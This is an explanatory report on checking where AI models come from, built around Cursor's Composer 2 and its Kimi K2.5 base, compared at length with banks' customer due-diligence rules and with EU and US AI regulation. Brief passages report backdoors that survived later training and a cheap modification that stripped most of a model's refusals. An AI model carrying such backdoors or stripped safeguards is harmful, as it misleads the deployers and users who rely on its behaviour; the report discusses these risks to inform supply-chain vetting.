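# Checking where AI models come from: what banks' know-your-customer rules can teach

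## Why would a company need to know where an AI model came from?

Model provenance is the history of how an AI model was made, including which earlier models its developers started from and what they did to them. It matters because many companies that sell AI products do not build the model from scratch. A developer takes a model that someone else has released, trains it further, renames it and passes it on, and the next developer may do the same. A deployer, meaning a company or public body that uses the model in its own products or operations, may know only the latest name. Banks face a similar problem when a customer is a company with other people behind it, and the law requires them to find out who those people are. Could deployers check models the way banks check customers? The story of a coding model called Composer 2 is a good place to start, because most of the people involved have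 commented publicly.

### Composer 2 and its hidden base

Cursor is the American company Anysphere's tool for writing software with AI. (SpaceX had renamed it Grok Build by early December 2026, as Smith reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026).) In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model under its own brand. The launch announcement, *Introducing Composer 2*, attributed the gains over the previous version to "our first continued pretraining run". Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Readers who knew the jargon might have guessed from "continued" that Cursor had started from an earlier model, but the announcement gave no hint whose model it was.

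On 19 March a developer who posts on X as Fynn identified the model underlying Cursor's Composer 2. Fynn had routed Cursor's traffic through a server on a local machine and found the model's internal label, kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast, in the outgoing request. Kimi K2.5 is a model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that counts Alibaba among its backers, and "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of further training. Çelebi (2026) collected the replies in *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5*. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the next day that Composer 2 "started from an open-source base", and added that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model had gone into that base. The same day, Moonshot's account on X congratulated Cursor and said it was using Kimi through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, "as part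 of an authorized commercial partnership" (full statement in Willison, 2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss".

Cursor later disclosed more. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5, and Rush thanked the team behind that model in a post on Cursor's blog, *A technical report on Composer 2*. When Cursor released the successor, Composer 2.5, that May, it named Kimi in the launch post. The original Composer 2 announcement still does not name Kimi, even in a version that links to the technical report.

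Moonshot had licensed the use, so nobody stole anything, but customers had little way to find out where the model came from. VentureBeat noted at the launch that Composer 2 appeared to be available only inside Cursor, so customers had no copy to examine. Fynn's trick worked only because of what Fynn called "probably an oversight". The previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this sort of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it in Composer 2 as well. A customer with an internal rule against Chinese models could have broken it without knowing it until someone happened to look. Customers also can't count on the seller to tell them. VentureBeat inferred that Cursor kept quiet because its valuation of nearly $30 billion rested on its being an AI research company, and because a Chinese base was a sensitive thing to advertise. Any seller in the same position would have the same incentive.

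### How one model becomes another

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, and training adjusts them. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are active at a time. Moonshot publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and alter it, which makes Kimi an open-weight model. When a developer builds a new model from such a file, the original is called the base model and the new one is called a derivative.

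One way to make a derivative is fine-tuning, which means training the base model a little further on chosen examples, such as a company's past customer-service replies. Cursor trained its model much more extensively. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor's researchers compared possible bases on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, how much they knew about coding, how well they kept track of a changing state and how efficiently they would run. They chose Kimi K2.5 and trained it on a large mixture of data, most of it code. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks in conditions close to a real Cursor session and the training reinforced whatever had led to good solutions.

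Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, for instance by averaging them, and may involve no training. Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run by storing each weight with fewer digits or deleting weights that contribute little. Any of these steps changes the file, so a search for identical copies of the base model will miss the modified version.

Distillation is different, because no weights change hands. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and only needs to be able to send the teacher questions and keep its answers. Developers often distil their own models, or distil others' with permission. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) concerns distillation without permission. The chairmen cited an April 2026 White House memo warning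 of industrial-scale campaigns, mostly from China, to distil American models through proxy accounts, and they described Moonshot as one of the companies publicly implicated in such campaigns. If the accusation is true of Kimi K2.5, then Composer 2 is an American model built on a Chinese model that was itself trained partly on the outputs of American models.

How a company gets a model also affects what it can learn about the model. A company that downloads the weights can run them on servers it chooses. It does not have to send its data to the publisher, the publisher cannot change or withdraw the copy, and the company's engineers can inspect the weights. A company that uses a model over the internet sends its requests to whoever runs the model and sees only a name and the output. The provider can replace the model overnight. Composer 2 involved both kinds of access. Moonshot had published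 Kimi's weights for anyone to inspect, but Cursor's customers used Composer 2 over the internet and could not inspect its weights.

### Six different questions about origin

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) separates six kinds of supply-chain information that people tend to lump together as "origin". The study is by the networking company Cisco and VAIL, a firm that compares models by their behaviour.

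Organisational attribution covers who developed, released, licensed or distributed the model. For Composer 2, that is Anysphere. Weight provenance is the chain of base models and alterations that led to the model. Cursor made Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 in two stages. Chang and colleagues use "model provenance" on its own to mean only weight provenance, and this report does the same from here on.

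Data provenance concerns the material that developers trained a model on, and national labels already become less accurate here. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) repeats a Forbes figure that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories. Two congressional committees cited the figure without confirming it.

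A fourth kind is called model-mediated training influence. Developers often use one model to write training examples for another, grade its answers or supply worked reasoning. NVIDIA, the American chip company, documents that it used models from Alibaba's Qwen family to produce synthetic data for its Nemotron models. Chang and colleagues count formal distillation as part of weight provenance but currently leave out training on synthetic data alone. In both cases one model learns from another's output, so a deployer who worries about inherited behavior has reason to ask about both.

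Operational control means who hosts an AI system, who updates it and who keeps technical authority over it. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States and has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The weights come from Alibaba, but Airbnb decides where the models run and what data they receive. The investigators were critical of the arrangement but accepted that it substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

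The last part of the record is the model's behavioural characteristics, meaning how it acts when someone tests it. These can differ greatly from what the rest of the record would suggest. The newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu originally refused roughly 95% of the harmful requests in one assessment. Bot Mutiny reports, from the same congressional document, that further work costing an estimated $4,400 cut the refusal rate to between 3% and 6%. The altered model has almost the same weight history as the original but behaves in nearly the opposite way. Two models may also behave alike because they learned from similar data, even though neither descends from the other.

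### What "American" and "Chinese" leave out

People usually reduce all six answers to one word, which hides differences like those within the Nemotron family. Of the 46 Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue, the documentation lists a Qwen base for 27, a base that NVIDIA developed itself for ten, and a base from Meta's Llama family for nine. An American company published all 46, but only 19 started from American weights, and even some of those may have trained on text generated by Qwen models. Chang and colleagues use the term "provenance entanglement" for technical ancestry that crosses company and national borders, whatever the release label suggests.

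A publisher's home country helps settle which courts can hear a complaint and which government can put pressure on the firm. It is much less useful for the concerns deployers usually have when they ask about origin. A hospital worried about patient records needs to know who operates the system, while a software firm worried about hidden flaws needs the weight history. Researchers have planted backdoors in models, meaning behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which such backdoors survived later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and, with a specially constructed backdoor, distillation into a new model. These laboratory experiments do not show that every trait of a base model survives every alteration. But they do mean that Robinson's point about the quarter share of computing power cannot settle the matter, because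 the share measures how much work Cursor added, not which of Kimi's traits that work removed.

A company may also need to know which base model a product uses because that model's licence can bind whoever builds on it. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor's early silence might have fallen short of the attribution that Kimi's licence required, although Robinson maintained that Cursor was following the licence. Terms can also tighten between releases. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) found that new licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

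### How common the problem is

Nobody can count very precisely how many derivative models are in use, because free downloads leave no sales records. The committees' chairmen describe a model that someone can have "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", with nothing to show where it came from. The available figures are indirect. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for sharing open models, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the committees' November 2026 report. But downloads are a loose guide to use, since one company may download a model once and run it for years while another's software downloads the same file every night. The House Select Committee on China cited an estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, but qualified it with "reportedly".

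The evidence from individual companies is firmer. NVIDIA alone accounts for at least 27 Qwen derivatives. Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a second model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and running costs. It could stop using most of them almost at once, but replacing one that is part of a larger system could take up to six months, so learning that model's origin late would be expensive.

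Companies choose Chinese models mostly for technical and financial reasons. VentureBeat argued in March that Cursor had few Western alternatives, because OpenAI's largest open-weight model keeps only 5.1 billion weights active at a time, compared with Kimi's 32 billion. In the ranking the committees consulted in the autumn, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. But companies also face political pressure to avoid Chinese models, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Cursor may drop them.

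### The shell company comparison

A shell company has a name and a registration but little or no business of its own. Criminals use them because a bank that reads only the paperwork won't see who controls the money. Anti-money-laundering rules therefore require banks to identify the beneficial owner, the real person who owns or controls the customer, and to look harder where the risk is greater. These checks are commonly called "know your customer". A renamed derivative resembles a shell company because it has a new name and publisher on the paperwork but an older model underneath. Unlike the hidden owner of a shell company, who still gives the orders, Moonshot cannot control a copy of Kimi on somebody else's server. But a derivative does carry forward whatever earlier training left in the weights, together with any licence terms, and a deployer can't assess either without knowing what the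 base model was.

Governments and researchers have also proposed know-your-customer schemes in which cloud providers would check who rents computing power to train AI, and AI developers would check who uses their models. Provenance vetting checks the model itself rather than the customer.

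## How do banks decide how closely to check a customer?

A bank has to find out who is behind a shell company, but most of its customers are ordinary people and firms with nothing to hide. Investigating every customer that thoroughly would be very expensive and would drive many of them away. International standards therefore give banks a fixed set of checks and let the depth of each check vary with the risk.

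The checks come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989. FATF wrote its first Recommendations in 1990 to fight the laundering of drug money, and later extended them to other crimes and the financing of terrorism. FATF (2012) set out the current version, which has been amended many times since. The Recommendations are not law, but more than 180 countries have endorsed FATF's standards, and each writes its own laws to put them into effect. Assessors examine how well each country has done this, and FATF publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. A bank's exact duties depend on national law, but FATF's standards are the common basis.

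### The standard checks

Recommendation 10 requires banks to carry out customer due diligence when they take on a customer, when someone without an account makes a one-off transaction above $15,000 or €15,000, and for some wire transfers. They must also do so, whatever the amount, if they suspect money laundering or doubt the information they already hold. Banks may not keep anonymous accounts or accounts in obviously fictitious names.

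The bank first identifies the customer by finding out who they claim to be, then verifies the claim using what FATF calls "reliable, independent source documents, data or information". For a person, that usually means a passport or identity card. For a company, the bank needs proof that the company exists, such as a certificate of incorporation, along with its governing rules, the names of its senior managers and its address. If somebody opens the account on the company's behalf, the bank also checks who that person is and whether the company authorised them.

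Next the bank looks for the beneficial owner. FATF sets out a sequence for companies, in which the bank moves to the next step only if the previous one has not produced an answer:

1. The bank looks for people with a controlling share of the ownership. Countries may set a threshold, and FATF gives 25% as an example.
2. If nobody owns that much, or the bank doubts that the owners are really in charge, it looks for people who control the company by other means, such as a right to appoint the directors.
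3. If it still finds nobody, it records the senior managing official.

Suppose a company's main shareholder is a second company, and one woman owns all of the second company. She is the beneficial owner, although the first company's share register doesn't list her. At the third step, by contrast, the person the bank identifies may not be an owner.

In a trust, a settlor hands assets to a trustee, who manages them for the beneficiaries, and sometimes a protector oversees the trustee. Nobody owns the assets in the everyday sense, so the bank has to identify all of these people and anyone else with ultimate control. The bank doesn't have to identify the owners of a company that trades on a stock exchange if the exchange or the law already makes the company disclose them.

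The bank then establishes the purpose of the account so that it can later monitor for unusual payments. Staff or software compare the customer's transactions with what the bank knows about the customer's business. The bank also has to keep this information up to date, particularly for riskier customers.

Finally, the bank must keep transaction records for at least five years, in enough detail to reconstruct individual payments, so that a prosecutor could use the records as evidence. It must keep identification documents, account files and its own analysis for at least five years after the customer relationship ends.

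A bank that cannot complete the checks must refuse or close the account and consider reporting the customer. Countries may let a bank finish verifying an identity shortly after opening the account if waiting would interrupt normal business and the bank controls the risk, for instance by capping the customer's transactions in the meantime. The bank doesn't have to verify a customer again for each transaction unless it has reason to doubt its earlier work. It may also use another firm's identity checks, under certain conditions, but remains responsible for them.

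### Rating the risk

FATF's Recommendation 1 requires countries and banks to make their measures proportionate to the risks they identify, which is known as the risk-based approach. FATF still expects banks to apply every due diligence check in Recommendation 10 and use the risk to decide how far each check goes. A country may exempt a type of institution or activity altogether, but only in limited circumstances and after assessing the risk as low.

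To rate a customer, a bank considers several kinds of risk factor:

- **The customer.** Cash-intensive businesses, non-residents and companies that exist only to hold someone's personal assets are examples of higher risk. So are companies with nominee shareholders, who hold shares in their own names for somebody else, and companies whose ownership is strangely complicated for what they do. Public bodies and companies with disclosure duties on a stock exchange are examples of lower risk.
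- **The country.** Weak anti-money-laundering systems, sanctions and serious corruption raise the risk, while effective systems and little corruption lower it.
- **The product.** Private banking and anonymous transactions are riskier. Small life insurance policies and workplace pension schemes that take contributions from wages are safer, since a criminal would struggle to move much money through them.
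- **The delivery channel**, meaning how the bank and customer deal with each other. A customer who never meets the bank's staff may present more risk, but only if the bank lacks suitable safeguards.

The bank also considers the purpose of the account, the sums involved, and how long and how regularly the customer has used it. FATF provides no formula for combining these factors, so two banks could reasonably rate the same customer differently. It does tell banks to consider every relevant factor before choosing an overall rating, and to document their risk assessments so that they can show the basis for them.

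The rating then determines the depth of the checks. The table sets out FATF's examples, which countries and banks can adapt.

| Check | Simplified | Standard | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and beneficial owner | May verify after opening the account, for example once transactions pass a set amount; updates details less often | Verifies before or while opening the account | Gathers more information, such as occupation and assets; updates details more often |
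| Purpose | Infers it from the type of account | Establishes it, asking the customer where appropriate | Asks for more detail, including the reasons for transactions |
| Origin of the money | No special inquiry | Asks where necessary | Asks about source of funds or source of wealth |
| Approval | No special approval | No special approval | Senior management approves the relationship |
| Monitoring | Less scrutiny, with a reasonable monetary threshold | Compares transactions with the customer's profile | More frequent checks; picks out patterns to examine |

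Source of funds means where the money in the account came from. Source of wealth is broader and covers how the customer became rich. A bank can also require a risky customer to make the first payment from an account in their own name at another bank with similar standards, so that at least one other institution has already checked the customer.

A bank doesn't have to check a customer equally closely at every stage. It could apply normal checks when it accepts the customer and simplified ones to the monitoring afterwards, or the other way round. FATF warns that a customer who is easy to identify may still need close monitoring. Whatever the customer's risk rating, the bank has to stop using simplified checks as soon as it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing.

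### Customers who are always high-risk

Banks must apply extra checks to some customers. The best-known group is politically exposed persons, people with prominent public positions who may have opportunities to take bribes or divert public money. For foreign officeholders, the bank must get senior management approval, take reasonable steps to establish the source of wealth and funds, and monitor the account more closely. The same applies to their family and close associates, and the rules apply whether the person is the customer or the beneficial owner. For domestic officeholders, the bank must take reasonable steps to find out whether someone holds such a position, but it has to add these measures only if the relationship is higher-risk.

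Banks must also do extra checks in correspondent banking, where one bank holds an account for a bank in another country and handles payments for it, often for people it has never dealt with directly. The bank holding the account has to look into the other bank's reputation, supervision and controls, and get approval from senior management. Enhanced checks are also mandatory for customers from countries where FATF has called for them.

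Some rules apply regardless of how risky a customer seems. Banks may not do business with shell banks, which have no real physical presence where they are registered. If the United Nations Security Council has put someone on its terrorism sanctions list, banks must freeze that person's money without delay.

### Red flags and suspicion reports

A red flag is a warning sign that calls for a closer check. FATF tells banks to examine complex, unusually large transactions and unusual patterns that have no apparent economic or lawful purpose. Governments publish more specific lists. For example, Perkins Coie's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* explains that a May 2026 US executive order directs the Treasury to issue an advisory describing red flags.

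Often there is an innocent explanation. For example, a large deposit may come from the sale of a house, which the sale contract will confirm. But if the bank still suspects that the money comes from crime or relates to terrorist financing, it must promptly report this to the national financial intelligence unit, a government body that analyses such reports and passes useful information to investigators. In the US, this unit is FinCEN, part of the Treasury.

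Banks must report suspicions even when they are far from having proof. The duty also applies if a bank has "reasonable grounds to suspect", even if nobody there was actually suspicious. The law must protect employees who report in good faith, even if they don't know which crime might be involved or it turns out that there was none. This protection makes it easier to speak up, but it does nothing to discourage banks from reporting too much.

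Banks must not tell a customer about a report of suspicious activity. FATF calls this "tipping off". The ban can conflict with the bank's duty to check customers, because a sudden request for documents may alert a criminal. If the bank reasonably believes that further checks would tip off the customer, FATF allows it to skip them and file a report instead.

American regulators tried to clear up some of the confusion with a joint statement in September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the statement confirms that banks must keep the report secret but can discuss the underlying transactions. For instance, they can ask a customer where money came from or explain that an account restriction may relate to suspected fraud.

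Financial intelligence units can also find patterns that no single bank would see. FinCEN linked 33,904 reports filed between September 2023 and December 2025 to suspected digital-asset investment scams involving about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity.

### Three customers

Three invented customers show how the rating works. The first is a retired teacher who wants a basic account to receive her pension and pay household bills. The bank records her name, date of birth and address and checks them against an identity document. She is acting for herself, so there is no separate beneficial owner to identify. The bank can infer the account's purpose from its type and the regular pension payments, and can keep monitoring light. If the account has tight limits on its use, it may also fit FATF's example of lower-risk products that widen access to banking.

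That would change if strangers began paying money into the account and the teacher sent it abroad the same day. She might be a money mule, someone who moves criminals' money through their own account, perhaps without realising it. The bank would have to examine the payments and drop the simplified checks if it became suspicious. If her son became a minister in another country, the bank would also have to apply the extra measures for foreign politicians, which cover their relatives too. But FATF allows the extent of those measures to vary with the risk, so confirming that her money comes from a modest pension shouldn't take long.

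The second customer is a local restaurant, run as a company by two sisters who own 80% and 20% of the shares. The bank collects its certificate of incorporation, governing rules, address and directors' names, and verifies the identity of whichever sister opens the account. With a 25% threshold, only the majority shareholder counts as a beneficial owner, unless the other sister controls the business in some other way. The bank also asks what card payments, cash deposits, wages and supplier bills to expect.

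Restaurants take a lot of cash, which FATF gives as an example of a higher-risk feature because criminals can mix illegal cash with real takings. If a restaurant has local owners, a simple ownership structure and an ordinary account, a sensible bank might still apply standard checks at the start, then watch its cash deposits more closely than a law firm's.

Suppose the sisters expected to deposit €6,000 in cash a week, but their deposits rise to €30,000 while the restaurant still has 40 seats. The bank would ask for till records. A new catering business could explain the increase, but without a good explanation the rating would go up and the bank might have to file a report. The rating would also probably rise if an offshore company with nominee shareholders bought the restaurant. Several years of steady trading, or a move from cash to cards, could bring it down.

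The third customer is an offshore company that wants a private banking account for its investments. A professional trustee holds all its shares. The trust's settlor is the brother of a government minister in another country, and its beneficiaries are the brother's children. The bank collects the same company documents as it did for the restaurant. To trace the ownership further, it needs the trust deed and the identities of the settlor, the trustee, any protector and the beneficiaries. It also has to find out whether anyone else has ultimate control, for example through a power to replace the trustee.

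Because the brother is a close relative of a foreign politician, the bank must run enhanced checks on him. Senior managers have to approve the account, and the bank has to ask how he became wealthy and where this particular money came from. If he says he sold a construction company, the bank might ask for the sale contract and the company's past accounts, and check how much of the company's work came from the politician's government. After that, the bank has to monitor the account closely.

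Good answers might persuade the bank to accept the customer, but they wouldn't remove the need for enhanced checks. If the minister served in the bank's own country, the bank would have to judge the risk for itself. It would probably still choose enhanced checks, because the case would still involve an offshore holding company, a trust and private banking. If the trustee refused to identify the beneficiaries, the bank would have to turn the company away and consider filing a report.

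### What FATF changed in 2025

The risk-based approach lets banks check a low-risk customer, such as a teacher, less closely. Banks may still do more than necessary, because a bank that checks too little may face a penalty, while one that checks too much mostly inconveniences its customers. In February 2025, FATF changed Recommendation 1 and related notes to encourage lighter checks. FATF (2025) linked the decision to the roughly 1.4 billion people without a bank account and to earlier findings that poor use of the risk-based approach could contribute to financial exclusion.

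In one change, FATF replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout the Recommendations. It said it wanted to clarify the idea and bring its language closer to that of people working on financial inclusion. The new glossary entry gives both words the same meaning, that a measure should correspond to the level of risk and effectively mitigate it, so the substitution on its own changes little.

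The change to simplified measures is more substantial. FATF used to say that countries "may decide to allow" them where risks were lower, but now requires countries to "allow and encourage" them. *Revisions to Recommendation 1* (2025), from FATF's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, explains that countries can encourage them through guidance or outreach and don't need to copy the phrase into their laws. FATF also told supervisors to look at how banks reduce risks, partly to keep supervisors from pushing banks into excessive checks. Another amendment added the condition about safeguards to the risk factor for remote customers, because opening accounts remotely has become normal in many countries.

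In June 2025 FATF updated its guidance on financial inclusion to match the amended Recommendations. The guidance is not binding and sets out no single model. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site, it includes case studies of tiered checks, digital identity systems and ways to serve people in conflict zones, where the risk isn't low but people still need banking. FATF amended the Recommendations again in June 2026, but FATF (2026) described this as a change to Recommendation 6, which now protects humanitarian aid from sanctions measures.

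### Reforms in the EU and the US

The European Union is making its rules more uniform. Until now it has mostly relied on directives, which each member state turns into its own law. International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026) reports that the 27 countries ended up with differing rules and gaps in supervision that criminals could exploit. In 2024 the EU adopted an Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* reports that the regulation covers banks, insurers, crypto-asset firms, lawyers, estate agents and others.

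On 30 September 2026 a new EU authority, AMLA, published its final draft of the standards on what firms must collect for standard, simplified and enhanced checks, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026). The European Commission must still approve it. Firms won't have to update every existing customer's file by July 2027. Mondaq's *AMLR ahead AMLA holds first public hearings on draft RTS* reports that AMLA expects them to start with high-risk customers. From 2028 AMLA will also directly supervise high-risk financial firms that operate in at least six member states, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA publishes its final report on draft ITS on cooperation* (2026).

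In the United States, regulators want banks to spend less effort on low-risk customers. On 7 April 2026, FinCEN proposed a new rule for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, which it said would let banks move resources to higher-risk areas and away from a "check-the-box" exercise (FinCEN, 2026). Once a bank had properly established its programme, its regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first. The Federal Reserve proposed matching changes in July, but FinCEN's rule was still a proposal in late October. If FinCEN adopts the rule unchanged, it will take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues it, according to K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule* (2026).

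FinCEN issued a separate proposal on customer due diligence on 17 November. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports that the rule would specify what banks must collect about each beneficial owner and confirm that they can ask for more. The rule would also make permanent FinCEN's February decision that banks need not re-identify a company's owners each time it opens another account. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

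FinCEN has permanently ended the requirement for American companies to report their beneficial owners to the government. Banks still have to find out who those owners are, as Sanneh reported in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (2026), but for most American companies they will have no federal ownership filing to check the answer against.

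## What must companies already check before they use an AI model?

Companies usually don't have to check where an AI model came from. A bank has to trace a shell company's owner itself, and regulators can punish a bank that doesn't look. By contrast, AI laws put most of their duties on the firms that make models and AI products. The main exception is work for the US government, where some models are banned. Much official guidance recommends asking about a model's origin, but companies aren't legally required to follow it.

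### The EU's AI Act

In the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, "deployer" has a narrow meaning: a company that uses a finished AI system at work. A company that builds an AI product on somebody else's model and puts its own name on it is the "provider" of an AI system. Under these definitions, Airbnb would be the provider of its customer-service assistant, while a law firm that subscribes to a chatbot would be a deployer. Both put AI to use, so "builder" and "user" are clearer terms.

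Article 53 covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The company that releases such a model must give those companies enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the intended tasks, the release date, the licence, the number of weights, and the type and provenance of the training data. The list doesn't include the names of earlier models.

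Article 53 also requires the model's provider to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for this summary has a space to name any general-purpose models that the provider modified, and any models it used to generate synthetic training data. On paper, this is the closest thing in AI law to a public register of beneficial owners. But Article 53 doesn't require a company building on the model to read the summary or check whether it is true.

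The first of two large gaps concerns small modifications. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Going by Cursor's figures, its own training of Composer 2 took roughly three times as much computing power as the Kimi base. That is far above the threshold, so if Cursor offers the model in the EU, its summary should name Kimi. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand support tickets would fall far below the threshold. Merging and compression may need almost no computing power, so a developer could merge two models and rename the result without having to publish a summary.

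The second gap is an exemption for open models. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and architecture, doesn't have to prepare documentation for builders, though it must still provide the public summary. The exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The guidelines also exclude licences that restrict commercial use, so the new Chinese licences that require some large users to negotiate a separate agreement probably don't qualify. Even so, the exemption removes the documentation requirement for much of the market in which renamed derivatives are easiest to make.

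The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A provider that hid a base model could now face a fine, but Article 53 does not let the Commission act against a builder who never asked which base model was used.

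### High-risk uses in the EU

The Act is stricter about high-risk systems. Some are software for sensitive decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan, and others are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

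Article 25 determines who is responsible when several companies are involved in a high-risk system. A company that puts its own name on one becomes its provider, unless a contract allocates the duties differently. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. For example, a firm that turned a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants would take on all the duties of a provider. A firm that renames a product therefore has a strong reason to find out what is inside it.

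The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components, specifying what information and technical help they will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It's hard to see how a company that downloads an open-weight model could comply. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer, and a company that built a high-risk system in the same way would have no agreement with the model's developer.

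The builder of a high-risk system must also write technical documentation that covers any pre-trained systems it took from third parties and how it modified them. This requires the builder to record where a model came from, but only one step back. A builder who used a renamed derivative of another model could in good faith record only the new name, much as a bank might record the first company in an ownership chain without asking who owns it.

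Article 26 requires users to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative. They must also tell people when the system helps make certain decisions about them. A hospital or an employer could meet all these duties without knowing which model it was using.

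### Selling to the US government

The United States has no general law about the origin of AI models that private companies use, but it does have rules about what the government buys. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must keep AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek off its systems, and contractors may not use it in their defence work, subject to waivers. A contractor can comply only if it knows whether a product is built on a DeepSeek model, so the ban creates a duty to check but doesn't specify a method.

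In June 2025 members of Congress from both parties introduced a broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act. MeriTalk reported that the bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party or other foreign adversaries, with exceptions. In November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees were still recommending a government-wide ban.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies buy through, has tried to add rules about the origin of AI systems to those contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of a new contract clause, defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". It prohibited foreign systems in GSA contracts, including any components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities"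 (quoted in Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*). Kimi would presumably have counted as a component of Composer 2, so a contractor would have had to trace where the weights came from.

GSA dropped that ban in June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the second draft contained only a preference for language models developed, managed and operated by companies incorporated in the US, which is much easier to satisfy. Anysphere is an American company, and it could argue that it developed Composer 2, regardless of who trained the base model. Chang and colleagues distinguish six kinds of origin information. The first draft covered weight provenance as well as organisational attribution, while the second relied mostly on attribution and operational control.

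The June draft did follow the supply chain in another way. It applied to contracts in which a language model would process government data, and its requirements passed down to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, even those with no government contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). More than 75 comments had arrived by the August deadline, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Nvidia objected that the rule would shut open models out of government work, because the publisher of an open-weight model might never see government data and would have no way to accept the duties. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it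 doesn't control.

Both companies had a commercial interest in the answer, but they had found a real problem. A bank can insist on documents because the customer wants the account, but the publisher of a free model usually doesn't know the contractor exists and gains nothing from filling in its forms.

GSA issued the clause on about 1 October as a "deviation", which allows an agency to use new contract terms before formal rulemaking has finished (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Robles reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026) that the clause would take effect on 19 October and that GSA had made some of the changes industry groups wanted.

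White House officials said in August that they would review only closed models for security risks, Will reported, although they left room to change this later. A contractor that wants to use an open-weight model therefore can't expect the government to check it.

### What NIST recommends

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In July 2024 it added a profile for generative AI, which lists third-party components as a separate risk. NIST was concerned that developers may obtain data or models improperly or vet them badly, and that companies using the resulting systems may then struggle to find the cause of a fault.

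Several of the many actions suggested in the profile come close to checking where a model comes from. NIST suggests that companies keep an inventory of their AI systems that records the underlying foundation models, their versions and how the company gets access to them. Companies can also keep lists of approved suppliers, assess suppliers for the intended use, test for value-chain problems such as poisoned training data, and re-assess the risks after fine-tuning a third-party model. NIST also suggests reading developers' model cards, which describe a model's training and limits.

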